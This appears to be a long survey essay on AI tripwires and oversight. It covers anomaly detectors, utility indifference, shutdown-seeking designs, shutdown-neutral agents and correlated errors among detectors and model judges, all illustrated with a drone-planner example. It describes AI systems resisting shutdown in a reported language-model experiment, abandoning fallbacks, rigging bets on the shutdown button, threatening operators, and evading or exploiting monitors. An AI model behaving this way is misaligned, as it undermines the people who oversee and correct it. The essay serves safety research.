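Such a correlation can arise even when the planner has no incentive to quiet the detector. For example, a low, direct route may score well because it is short, and the detector may pass it because the records contain many low flights. Indifference removes the planner's incentive to look for features that quiet the detector, but features that raise the score can still quiet it by accident. Bakshi and Bose's experiments suggest that designers should measure the detector's miss rate on the planner's own proposals.

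The cap can also fail if designers allow retries, or if they train several indifferent planners and keep the one that completes the most tasks.

Finally, the cap applies to each decision separately, so a fleet of 100 drones that each make one such decision a day would average about one dangerous flight a day.

### No motive to preserve the fallback

Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three requirements for a switch that changes an AI's goal. The AI should not want to prevent the switch from being pressed, should not want to cause it to be pressed, and should want to keep it working even if the AI can modify itself. Indifference does little to meet the third requirement.

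Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with their correction will give up any amount of its ability to shut down for even the smallest gain in its ordinary goal. In their example, the agent writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent won't make the machines obey a shutdown command if doing so takes even slightly more effort, although its shutdown goal penalizes machines that keep running.

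The same thing could happen to the drone's fallback. Suppose the drone can gain one point by leaving behind a reserve battery that it needs only for an emergency landing. With the battery, the delivery is worth 100 and the landing 0. Without it, the delivery is worth 101 and the landing becomes a crash worth −1,000. The compensation after an alarm is 100 in the first case and 1,101 in the second, so it offsets the entire loss in points from the crash. The planner's expected score is 100 with the battery and 101 without it, so it leaves the battery behind.

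Designers can forbid the planner from making moves that would lose the fallback. For example, Sinha and colleagues' fallback-safe controller rejects any move that would make the recovery set unreachable. But such a rule covers only the ways of losing the fallback that its designers have modelled.

The problem becomes more serious if the AI can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky, in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, argues that an AI indifferent to a safety measure in its own code would tend to leave that code out of its next version. He thinks the AI needs a positive motive to keep such measures. Armstrong was more hopeful in 2010. He expected an indifferent AI to replace its goal only with another indifferent goal unless it had a special reason not to, but he warned that this wasn't guaranteed.

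In later work, he and O'Rourke acknowledge a similar weakness in the corrective rewards that move an agent from one goal to another. An agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction. They suggest having the correction cancel slightly less than the full reward expected from the new goal. They think this would make the correction more stable and that the agent would probably still behave as intended.

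### Distorted bets

An agent with Soares and colleagues' correction ranks its actions by the score it expects if nobody presses the shutdown button. It can raise that score by arranging for the button to be pressed whenever things go badly. In their example, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The correction also gives the agent 10 points when the arm presses the button, so the agent builds the arm.

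A detector that keeps checking during the flight could cause similar choices. Suppose wind and calm are equally likely. An ordinary route never triggers an alarm and is worth 100 in calm air and 40 in wind, for an average of 70. A more exposed route is worth 90 in calm air, but in wind the drone drifts so far that the alarm always sounds and the drone lands. The exposed route is worth 90 when no alarm sounds, so the indifferent planner chooses it. If landing is worth nothing, the exposed route averages only 45.

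This distortion disappears if the detector checks only the plan before take-off, because its verdict then carries no information about the wind. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent without access to its own button might commit to doing damage after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

They suggest that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might solve this problem, and think the failure to preserve shutdown will be harder to fix. Armstrong and O'Rourke develop one such approach, in which the reward depends on what would have happened under a default policy. The concert robot is rewarded for serving customers who would have a wristband if it had checked everybody's identity. It can't influence who those customers are, so it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this method doesn't suit cases where people want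 real control over the agent through the event itself. This applies to an anomaly detector, because its alarm has to respond to the plan the planner actually chose.

### Neutrality about when the agent stops

Compensation makes the two branches exactly equal in value, and any error in the balance restores the planner's motive to influence the alarm. In 2025, Elliott Thornley, the philosopher whose shutdown theorem Thorstad criticized, proposed an agent that doesn't compare the branches at all. As Thorstad describes the proposal, the agent prefers one possible history to another only if it runs for the same time in both before shutting down.

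A drone of this kind might prefer three deliveries to two in an eight-hour day, and two to one in a four-hour day. But it would have no preference between any four-hour day and any eight-hour day, and adding deliveries to the longer day wouldn't create one. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random between the two.

He adds a condition that he expects any competent agent to meet. The agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them. This makes it neutral, meaning that it never makes a sacrifice just to change when it is likely to shut down. Suppose that interfering with the detector lowers the drone's score by 5 points whether it stops after four hours or eight. Interference is then worse for each length of day, so the drone rejects it, even if an eight-hour day would earn far more. With some further conditions,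 the agent weighs its results for each length of day but ignores how its actions change the probabilities of those lengths. It can still give up points early in the day to earn more later.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that trains such agents by encouraging them to vary the length of their runs. They tested it in gridworlds where an agent could extend its run by moving onto a button. According to Thorstad, the trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness. However, the usefulness score compares an agent's performance with what is possible for each length of run, so a high score doesn't show that the agent completes as much work as one that always runs longer.

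One objection is that an agent that is perfectly neutral between a short and a long game presses the button half the time, which suggests that it would also resist shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that outside such games, no action guarantees when an agent will stop. Whether the agent allows or resists shutdown, it has some chance of running for any given length of time. Resisting also uses up time or energy, so Thornley concludes that a neutral agent will reliably allow shutdown.

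This reply depends on resistance leaving the agent worse off at some lengths and better off at none. Thornley accepts that there are exceptions. An agent may block its own shutdown by accident, for example by building something on top of the only switch. It may also take successful resistance as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to achieve more if it survives. He considers such cases manageable, partly because designers can install several switches and make the agent lose more by resisting. Neutral agents can also make distorted bets like the one on the coin, but Thornley expects the effort of arranging them in advance to discourage most such bets.

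He is less worried than Soares and colleagues about successors. A neutral agent that copies itself produces another neutral agent. To build a capable agent that isn't neutral, it would probably need a new training process, which people could watch for.

A neutral agent can still be reckless. Suppose a careful morning's work earns the drone 10 points and carries a 5% chance of a shutdown at noon, while a dangerous shortcut earns 12 points and carries a 90% chance. If the drone is still running after noon, it earns another 100 points. The expected total is 105 points for the careful plan and 22 for the shortcut. But a neutral drone takes the shortcut, because it earns 2 points more whether the drone stops at noon or flies all day.

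Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about whatever it neglected, as often as necessary. That works only for mistakes that people notice and survive. If they rely on the detector to notice, a neutral planner faces the same cap as an indifferent one. In the worked example, about one dangerous proposal in 100 would go ahead before anybody had a reason to retrain the planner.

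## Giving the planner a fallback it wants

An indifferent planner doesn't resist the fallback, but it has no reason to keep it working. Some researchers therefore want to make the fallback the planner's main goal. In their designs the fallback is shutdown, as it is for a tripwire. A planner that values shutdown above everything gains nothing by disabling the mechanism that triggers it.

Such a planner would switch itself off at once if it could, and deliver no parcels. The designers therefore have to prevent it from shutting down until it finishes its work or develops a dangerous ability.

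### Rewards below zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They studied AIXI, a model of an ideal learner that no computer can run, and defined its death as the point after which it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They proved that the agent treats death exactly like an inescapable state that gives zero reward at every step. This zero follows from how the agent adds up its future rewards, so nobody has to program it.

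The range of the other rewards then determines whether the agent avoids death. Suppose the agent knows how its environment works and receives a reward of 0.9 per step for doing its job. Death gives zero, so the agent stays alive. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the job gives −0.1 per step and death still gives zero, so the agent takes any action certain to kill it. In standard models of reinforcement learning, by contrast, subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves behaviour unchanged.

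Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire. An ordinary tripwire needs an explicit condition the AI must not violate, and they doubt that any such condition would hold against a sufficiently intelligent system. An agent with negative rewards needs no stated condition, because once it became competent enough it would destroy itself instead of improving itself further. They call the proposal tentative and warn that such an agent is itself dangerous, and that a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design.

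### Shutdown as payment

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) added a way to get useful work from such a system. Shutdown is the AI's only final goal, but the designers put obstacles in its way and remove them when it has completed enough tasks. If they are worried about hacking, for example, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code. The AI then has to work for access unless it learns to break the code, in which case it will open the safe and switch itself off.

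Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. Designers could define it as the AI's computing power falling below some threshold, and in training they could reward the AI whenever it pressed a shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson also expect this approach to be easier than indifference, which requires an exact balance between two goals.

Another advantage of shutdown over most simple goals is that an AI can't take further precautions after achieving it. An AI told to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it may keep using resources to make more. An AI told to shut down could still take extreme precautions beforehand, but Goldstein and Robinson think a straightforward attempt would usually be more reliable, since people might block a more elaborate plan.

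This kind of AI accepts shutdown but may resist other corrections. It would expect a new goal to make shutdown less likely, so it would have a reason to stop people from replacing its current one.

### Conitzer's safety valve

In Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), the AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is to do a useful task. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, and communicates with people through a narrow channel such as text. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak. They put a simple, fast and reliable shutdown button just outside the inner sandbox.

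Any ability that would worry the designers should let the AI out of the inner sandbox. If they are worried about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public web page, tell the AI about it, and arrange for a single visit to open the sandbox. If they fear that the AI will manipulate people, they can let it out for solving puzzles about what other people think, which should be easier than manipulating someone. An AI that can't do any of these things can't reach its primary goal, so it does best by working on the secondary one.

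Most tripwires must detect signs of danger in a system that may be hiding them. Conitzer describes his tripwire as one the AI wants to succeed, so an AI with a dangerous ability has a reason to use that ability on the button, which would reveal it.

He also sets out what a proof of safety would have to assume. For every dangerous combination of abilities, some combination that is lower in every respect must already be enough to leave the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system between these two levels before they build a stronger one. That system must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems. If these assumptions hold, nobody builds a dangerous system, because an earlier one will have shut itself down and the developers will have stopped there.

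Suppose an AI becomes dangerous at a hacking level of 8 and can leave the inner sandbox at 5. Developers who move from level 4 to level 6 get their warning in time. If they jump from 4 to 9 instead, they get no warning, and although the new system may still press the button, it can do a great deal of damage first. Conitzer calls his assumptions strong and says he lists them to show how hard it would be to make the design foolproof.

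### Reaching the goal in the wrong way

A planner could shut itself down destructively. Conitzer's extreme example is an AI that blows up the world. Goldstein and Robinson describe an AI that regards all its copies as itself and tries to destroy everything that might contain one. Rewarding only the press of a shutdown button doesn't solve this, because the AI might disconnect the button and then press it over and over. Conitzer suggests combining the two goals, so that the AI must shut down by pressing the button.

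Delay is also dangerous. An AI that could shut down now might first make major changes in the world to make its plan, or a backup plan, less likely to fail. It might also build other AIs to check that it had really shut down. Conitzer would tell the AI to shut down quickly and with little effect on anything else, but "little effect" is hard to define. He adds that an AI that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar AIs will choose might stay on briefly to help them shut down, because this would make it more confident that they would help it.

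The designers may also fail to link a dangerous ability to the button. If an AI can manipulate people through its text channel but can't solve any of the puzzles, it stays on and uses that ability for its secondary task. The designers therefore have to list the dangers beforehand, which anomaly detectors were supposed to make unnecessary. A partial list can still help, because an AI may develop a listed ability before one the designers missed.

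### When training instils something else

All of this assumes that the AI has the goal its designers stated. Conitzer points out that an AI trained earlier to complete every objective could postpone shutdown until it had done the secondary task as well as possible. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that their design offers little help if an AI behaves well only during tests or if its goal later changes.

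*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how training could reverse the intended effect. Steps towards shutdown are useful to an agent that is supposed to shut down. If the agent confuses a step's usefulness with reward, it will start to value the steps themselves and may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

Tests of language models give some idea of how closely a system follows a stated priority. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still avoided shutdown in 2% of runs when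 the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later removed the remaining resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence that models generally resist shutdown. The results are moderately encouraging for a safety valve, since clear wording nearly always worked. But the models only had to tolerate shutdown during a harmless task, whereas Conitzer's AI has to seek it as soon as it gains a dangerous ability.

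### Threats

A planner that can't reach the shutdown button might do harm, or threaten to, so that people press it. Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking designs because of this kind of manipulation.

Threats work unusually well for a shutdown-seeking planner. An AI that threatens people to get money risks being switched off and losing the money. A shutdown-seeking AI gets what it wants whether people give in to the threat or defend themselves by switching it off.

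Goldstein and Robinson reply that the designers can correct the environment after a failure. In their example, an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures instead, to get people to turn it off. The designers turn it off and adjust the next version so that the AI gains less from misbehaving than from doing the task. They could respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the AI running for a while with too little computing power to manipulate anybody or speed up the process. Goldstein and Robinson add that the objection would be decisive only if nobody could build an adequate environment, which they expect to be hard to show.

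A calculation shows when a slow shutdown would work. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 to the planner, and each step of delay multiplies this value by 0.99. Doing the task takes 100 steps and leads to shutdown 90% of the time, so it is worth about 0.33. Frightening the operators leads to shutdown after 5 steps 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.76. If a slow shutdown adds another 100 steps, the value of frightening them falls to 0.28, and the planner does the task. But if the task is harder and succeeds only half the time, attempting it is worth 0.18, and the planner goes back to frightening the operators. The delay would not affect a planner that doesn't mind waiting.

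The reply is convincing for disturbing pictures, because everyone survives the first failure and learns from it, but it is much weaker if the first failure could kill people. Conitzer's web page also offers some protection, since an AI that can frighten operators can probably persuade somebody to visit a page. But causing damage may require less skill than any of the escape routes, and an AI without the shutdown goal wouldn't have this reason to cause it.

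Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, to test the process, and then giving the deployed systems other goals. Users would face no threats of this kind, but the deployed systems would have no tripwire.

### Turning it back on

Goldstein and Robinson count the chance to try again as a major benefit of their design, but Conitzer sees it as one of the main dangers. After a shutdown, the obvious way for the operators to get the AI working again is to make shutdown harder. In the hacking example, suppose they raise the level needed to leave the inner sandbox by one after each shutdown. After three shutdowns, it has risen from 5 to 8, which leaves no safety margin because the AI is already dangerous at that level.

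Conitzer accepts that a restart can be reasonable if the operators first study what happened and learn something that justifies restarting. Restarting immediately with a stronger sandbox would make the original safeguard pointless. He worries that competing developers would do so repeatedly, and he thinks even careful repairs would probably fail eventually, when an ability nobody had anticipated appeared. Other methods that rely on switching off a suspicious AI face the same pressure.

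The pressure would be greater if people had come to depend on the system. Conitzer imagines a very capable AI that works for years without finding a way out and then suddenly finds one. Its users could return to an older version, but if the way out depended on a widely published discovery, the older version might find it too. He therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves. The AI would also waste less time trying to escape, since it should soon give up and turn to its task.

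Frequent restarts could also change what the planner does before it shuts down. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI seeking only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences against being permanently disabled while it was off. They think an AI that seeks permanent shutdown may have less reason to set up such defences. But if it expects people to turn it back on, it has a reason to prevent that before it shuts down.

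### The detector's part

Designers can't simply connect an anomaly alarm to the shutdown that the planner wants, because the planner would then try to set off the alarm. For example, the drone's planner could propose flying in circles over the sea and reach its main goal without delivering anything.

The designers could instead have the alarm trigger a landing while the planner keeps running. But landing doesn't satisfy the planner's primary goal of being shut down, and it interrupts the deliveries that are its secondary goal. The planner would again gain by keeping the detector quiet, unless the designers also made it indifferent to landing. Shutdown-seeking therefore removes the motive to avoid an alarm only when the alarm leads to shutdown.

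The safety valve can still help protect the detector. If the barrier around the detector's software and records is harder to break than the inner sandbox, an AI that could tamper with them could more easily reach the button. The detector wouldn't need to recognise tampering by such an AI, as long as the AI really preferred shutdown.

However, the detector still has to judge the plans for the secondary task correctly. In the worked example, a planner that searched a million routes within the detector's limit chose a dangerous one 29% of the time. Comparing routes doesn't require the ability to hack or manipulate people, so a planner that did only this would stay inside the inner sandbox. It would be unable to reach the shutdown button, and it would fly the dangerous route without setting off the detector.

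## Detectors that are independent of the planner and of each other

Even with a safety valve, the detector still has to judge the planner's ordinary work. Designers can try to make it more trustworthy by making it independent or by adding other independent detectors. But independence can mean three things, and a detector may be independent in one sense but not the others.

A detector can be independent of the planner in two ways. If its verdicts never reach the planner, during search or training, the planner can't favour plans because the detector is wrong about them. If its errors are unrelated to the planner's, it doesn't pass a plan for the same mistaken reason that gave the plan a high score. Detectors can also be independent of each other, with unrelated errors, so that a dangerous plan that gets past one is no more likely than other dangerous plans to get past the next.

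### Keeping the verdict away from the planner

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR.AI, considers a main AI system that acts in the world and helper systems that train or check it. It argues that a moderate search effort can find ways to exploit almost any current machine-learning system, however capable. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, in 97% of their games. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

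According to the essay, the risk that the main system will exploit a helper depends on the main system's ability and incentive to do so. If developers train the main system to earn high ratings from the helper, training can reward it for exploiting the helper's mistakes. Training doesn't directly reward fooling a helper that is used only to test the finished system. FAR.AI rates the risk as high when the helper is used for training and low to medium for testing tools, but describes these ratings as subjective.

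This separation is hard to maintain. Developers who stop a training run after the helper gives a bad verdict, or adjust the settings until the verdict improves, are selecting for systems that the helper approves of. The essay predicts that AI companies will do this because they won't want to abandon an expensive system over one failed check. A system with long-term goals might also try to pass a test that it expects, even if training never rewarded it for passing, though this would be harder without practice.

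FAR.AI recommends that the main system be unable to query a helper that only tests it, and that developers keep the test results out of training. An anomaly detector meets this standard if it vetoes plans after the planner has chosen them, and the planner can neither retry after a veto nor learn from the alarms.

### Mistakes the detector shares with the planner

Even a planner that ignores the detector may propose dangerous plans that look normal, especially if both learned from the same flight records. If low routes never hurt anybody in those records, the planner will underestimate their danger and the detector will rate them as normal.

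In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of overlap in language models, which developers often use to check the work of other models. They took multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

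Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. When they used one model's answers to grade the others, the resulting scores were too high for most models less accurate than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's were marked correct.

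Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap with a statistic that allows for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer when each samples an answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated. If the observed agreement is 70% and the expected agreement is 40%, κ is 0.5. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than they would if their errors were unrelated.

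Nine models then graded the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher grades to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this correlation, because good graders agree more with good models. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. They also compared 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes.

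Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't prove that similarity causes the favourable grades. They also measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from judging a plan. But the results suggest that buying the detector from a different company won't be enough to make it independent of the planner. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends directly measuring how much a checking model's errors overlap with those of the model it checks.

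The planner's and detector's errors overlap most when a model checks its own work. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a study in which 14 openly available models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when somebody else presented them.

### A second detector in the worked example

Adding detectors can greatly reduce risk if they fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time, where disaster requires all ten to fail. Disaster happens one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if the measures always fail together, the same as with a single measure.

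In the worked example, suppose the designers add a second detector that also misses 1% of dangerous plans, and the planner may choose only plans that pass both detectors. For simplicity, assume both detectors raise false alarms on the same 5% of harmless plans.

If the misses are independent, the two detectors both miss 0.01% of dangerous plans, and *m*, the share of all plans that are dangerous and unflagged, falls from 0.00001 to 0.0000001. If half of each detector's misses are the same plans, both miss 0.5% of dangerous plans and *m* falls only to 0.000005. The formula then gives these chances that the chosen plan is dangerous:

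| Candidates | One detector | Two detectors, half their misses shared | Two detectors, independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| 1,000,000 | 29% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 99% | 96% | 11% |

When the planner searches a million candidate plans, two independent detectors nearly eliminate the danger, while two that share half their misses reduce it by less than half. When it searches a billion, even two independent detectors leave about 100 dangerous plans unflagged, and the planner chooses one of them in one search out of nine.

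The planner's choices concentrate on plans that every detector misses. If a third detector misses the same 0.5% of dangerous plans, the chance at a million candidates stays at 16%. If every detector missed the same 0.1% of dangerous plans, the chance would be about 3.5%, however many detectors the designers added.

A less accurate detector can therefore be the better addition. If the second detector misses 10% of dangerous plans, but independently of the first, the chance at a million candidates is also about 3.5%, compared with 16% for a detector that misses only 1% but shares half its misses with the first. Dung and Mai similarly think AI safety research should often favour methods with unusual weaknesses over more reliable methods that fail in the same cases as the others.

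Designers can instead let the first detector limit the search and use the second only to veto the final plan, with no retries. With a billion candidates, the planner proposes a dangerous plan 99% of the time. An independent veto misses 1% of these, so about 1% of decisions lead to a dangerous flight, compared with 11% when both detectors limit the search. The drone lands in nearly all the other cases. If the detectors share half their misses, the veto passes about half of the dangerous proposals.

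### Separately written programs

Engineers have long hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the versions run side by side. The system can take the majority answer if there are three or more versions, or treat disagreement as an alarm if there are two. Swedish State Railways, for example, used two programs in a signalling system that turned the lights red when the programs' results differed.

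Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

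The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates imply about 126 if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. One California program failed 97 times, and one Virginia program failed on 94 of the same inputs. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

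In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so the shared failures didn't come from students copying their classmates. Several programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Some parts of the problem were probably harder for everybody, and the students largely agreed about which parts gave them trouble.

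Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, not that it is useless. They tested one small problem with mostly inexperienced programmers, although the most experienced real-time programmer's version also contained several shared faults. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports renewed interest in the method now that language models can write many versions cheaply.

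The inputs were also random, whereas the only dangerous plans open to a planner limited by several detectors are the ones they all miss.

Engineers would also need far fewer test plans if they could assume that detectors fail independently. If a detector catches all of about 300 dangerous test plans, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of such plans. An engineer who tested two detectors this way and multiplied the rates would claim that at most 0.01% of dangerous plans get past both. Without assuming independence, the engineer would need about 30,000 test plans to support that claim. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical software requires, and that the other arguments for it are too weak.

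### Panels of language models

Panels of AI judges have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, for 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

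effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With *k* = 9 judges, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human labellers disagreed, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible. But differences in how much the labellers disagreed explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

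If two detectors with 1% miss rates had errors this strongly correlated, about 0.4% of dangerous plans would get past both. The planner with a million candidates would then choose a dangerous plan about 13% of the time. These estimates are rough, because Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of the items, and rare misses may overlap more or less than common ones.

With three or more detectors, the correlation between pairs isn't enough to calculate the risk. Suppose each of three detectors misses 1% of dangerous plans, and any two of them both miss 0.4%. The share that all three miss could be anywhere from zero to 0.4%. In the million-candidate example, the chance of a dangerous choice could then be anywhere from zero to 13%.

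*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures the size of the effect. The study tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and a few of them may have faulty answer keys.

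Many of these studies focus on majority votes, which discard correct answers that only a minority of the panel gives. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. If an alarm sounds whenever any detector flags a plan, one correct detector is enough to catch a dangerous plan, but false alarms also become more common. Nine detectors that each flag 5% of harmless plans, independently of one another, would together stop 37% of them. Ideally, detectors would miss different dangerous plans but raise false alarms on the same harmless ones.

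Designers also cannot find shared errors by watching for disagreement among detectors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that if every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the ratings are the same as they would be if the answer were that much better. Bakshi and Bose's five robot scorers had this problem. To discover a shared error, designers need outside evidence, such as the real outcome of a plan.

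Afrin and Shihab also tested panels under a modest search. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and the answer with the highest average rating from the judges won. A panel of five judges picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than a single judge did. The panel still picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although 37% had a correct answer among the candidates.

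### Detectors that work differently

Checkers may share fewer mistakes when they use different methods than when they use different models. *Theoria* (2026) compared a checker that examines each step of an argument with two model judges that assess the argument as a whole. Depending on the pair of checkers, both were wrong on 14% to 36% of the problems that at least one got wrong. Together, the three caught 13 of about 15 errors (87%). But this is a small sample, and nobody had searched for arguments that would fool all three.

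Combining the methods also made the system more cautious. When *Theoria*'s checker and one of the judges both had to approve an answer, 95–96% of the approved answers were correct, about 4 to 5 percentage points more than with a single method. But they both approved answers to only 42–47% of the problems. In a system with a fallback, the remaining problems would trigger the fallback.

For the drone, one detector might compare routes with past flights while another simulates the flight and measures how close it comes to people. Both would still fail if they relied on the same outdated map. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* mentions a study of monitors that approve actions, in which every reliable way of fooling them came through a shared source of evidence. Separate sensors and data may therefore matter as much as separate methods.

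Knight and Leveson suggest looking for common weaknesses instead of trusting separate teams to avoid them. Hardware engineers study how several components could fail together and change the designs to prevent it. Detector designers could similarly collect dangerous plans that one detector missed and test the others on them. Dung and Mai analyzed theoretically how seven AI safety methods could fail together. They tentatively concluded that the methods share many ways of failing, but differ enough to make some combinations worthwhile.

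Different detectors may offer less protection once a planner can adapt to them. The program that FAR.AI's researchers trained to beat KataGo won only about 3% of its games against two other strong Go programs it had never practised against. But a Go player on the team adapted the program's strategy after a few games of trial and error and then frequently beat one of the two. A planner that can try again after each alarm might similarly learn to evade a second detector.

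## Hidden detectors and random checks

A planner can adapt to a detector only if it has some information about it, so designers may try to keep the detector hidden. Bostrom's tripwires rely on this secrecy. If the drone's planner doesn't know that anything examines its routes, it can't restrict its search to routes that pass. For its first proposal, the detector then works much like a veto applied after the planner has chosen a route. In the worked example with a million candidates, the drone makes a dangerous flight about 1% of the time, compared with 29% when the detector limits the search.

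Unlike indifference, secrecy doesn't require designers to read or change the planner's goal. The planner would still gain if the detector raised fewer alarms, but it doesn't know this, so secrecy protects the detector only until the planner finds out.

Secrecy, like indifference, doesn't stop a planner from preferring ordinary-looking plans for other reasons, perhaps because it learned by imitating past flights. The detector will miss more of the dangerous routes that such a planner proposes.

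Even a vague suspicion that a detector exists can affect the planner's choice of route. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of an alarm from 0.3 to 0.1 was worth 20 points to a planner that knew about the detector. If the planner thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that such a detector exists, the same cut is worth 2 points, so it will accept a route up to about 2 points worse. But because it doesn't know which dangerous routes the detector misjudges, it can only favour ordinary routes in general, which is partly what the designers want.

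### What an alarm gives away

A hidden detector becomes less secret with use. When the drone lands instead of delivering its parcel, a planner that learns from results gets evidence that a detector flagged the route, and a completed delivery is evidence that none did. Designers reveal more about it when they respond to an alarm by retraining the planner or adjusting its settings, which is why FAR.AI wanted developers to keep test results out of training.

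Information can leak even when the test stays secret. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes competitions run by the company Kaggle, in which contestants submit a predictive model, receive its score on a hidden test set, and then submit another. At the end, the organisers score the best entries on a second set that nobody has used. The comparison often shows that contestants had fitted their models to the quirks of the first set, although they had never seen it.

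Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use the number of answers a questioner has received to bound the chance that its next question gives a misleading result. After *k* yes-or-no answers, the questioner has seen one of at most 2^*k* possible sequences, and its next question can depend on the hidden data only through that sequence. If each question fixed in advance has at most a chance β of giving a misleading result, the chance for the next question is at most 2^*k* × β.

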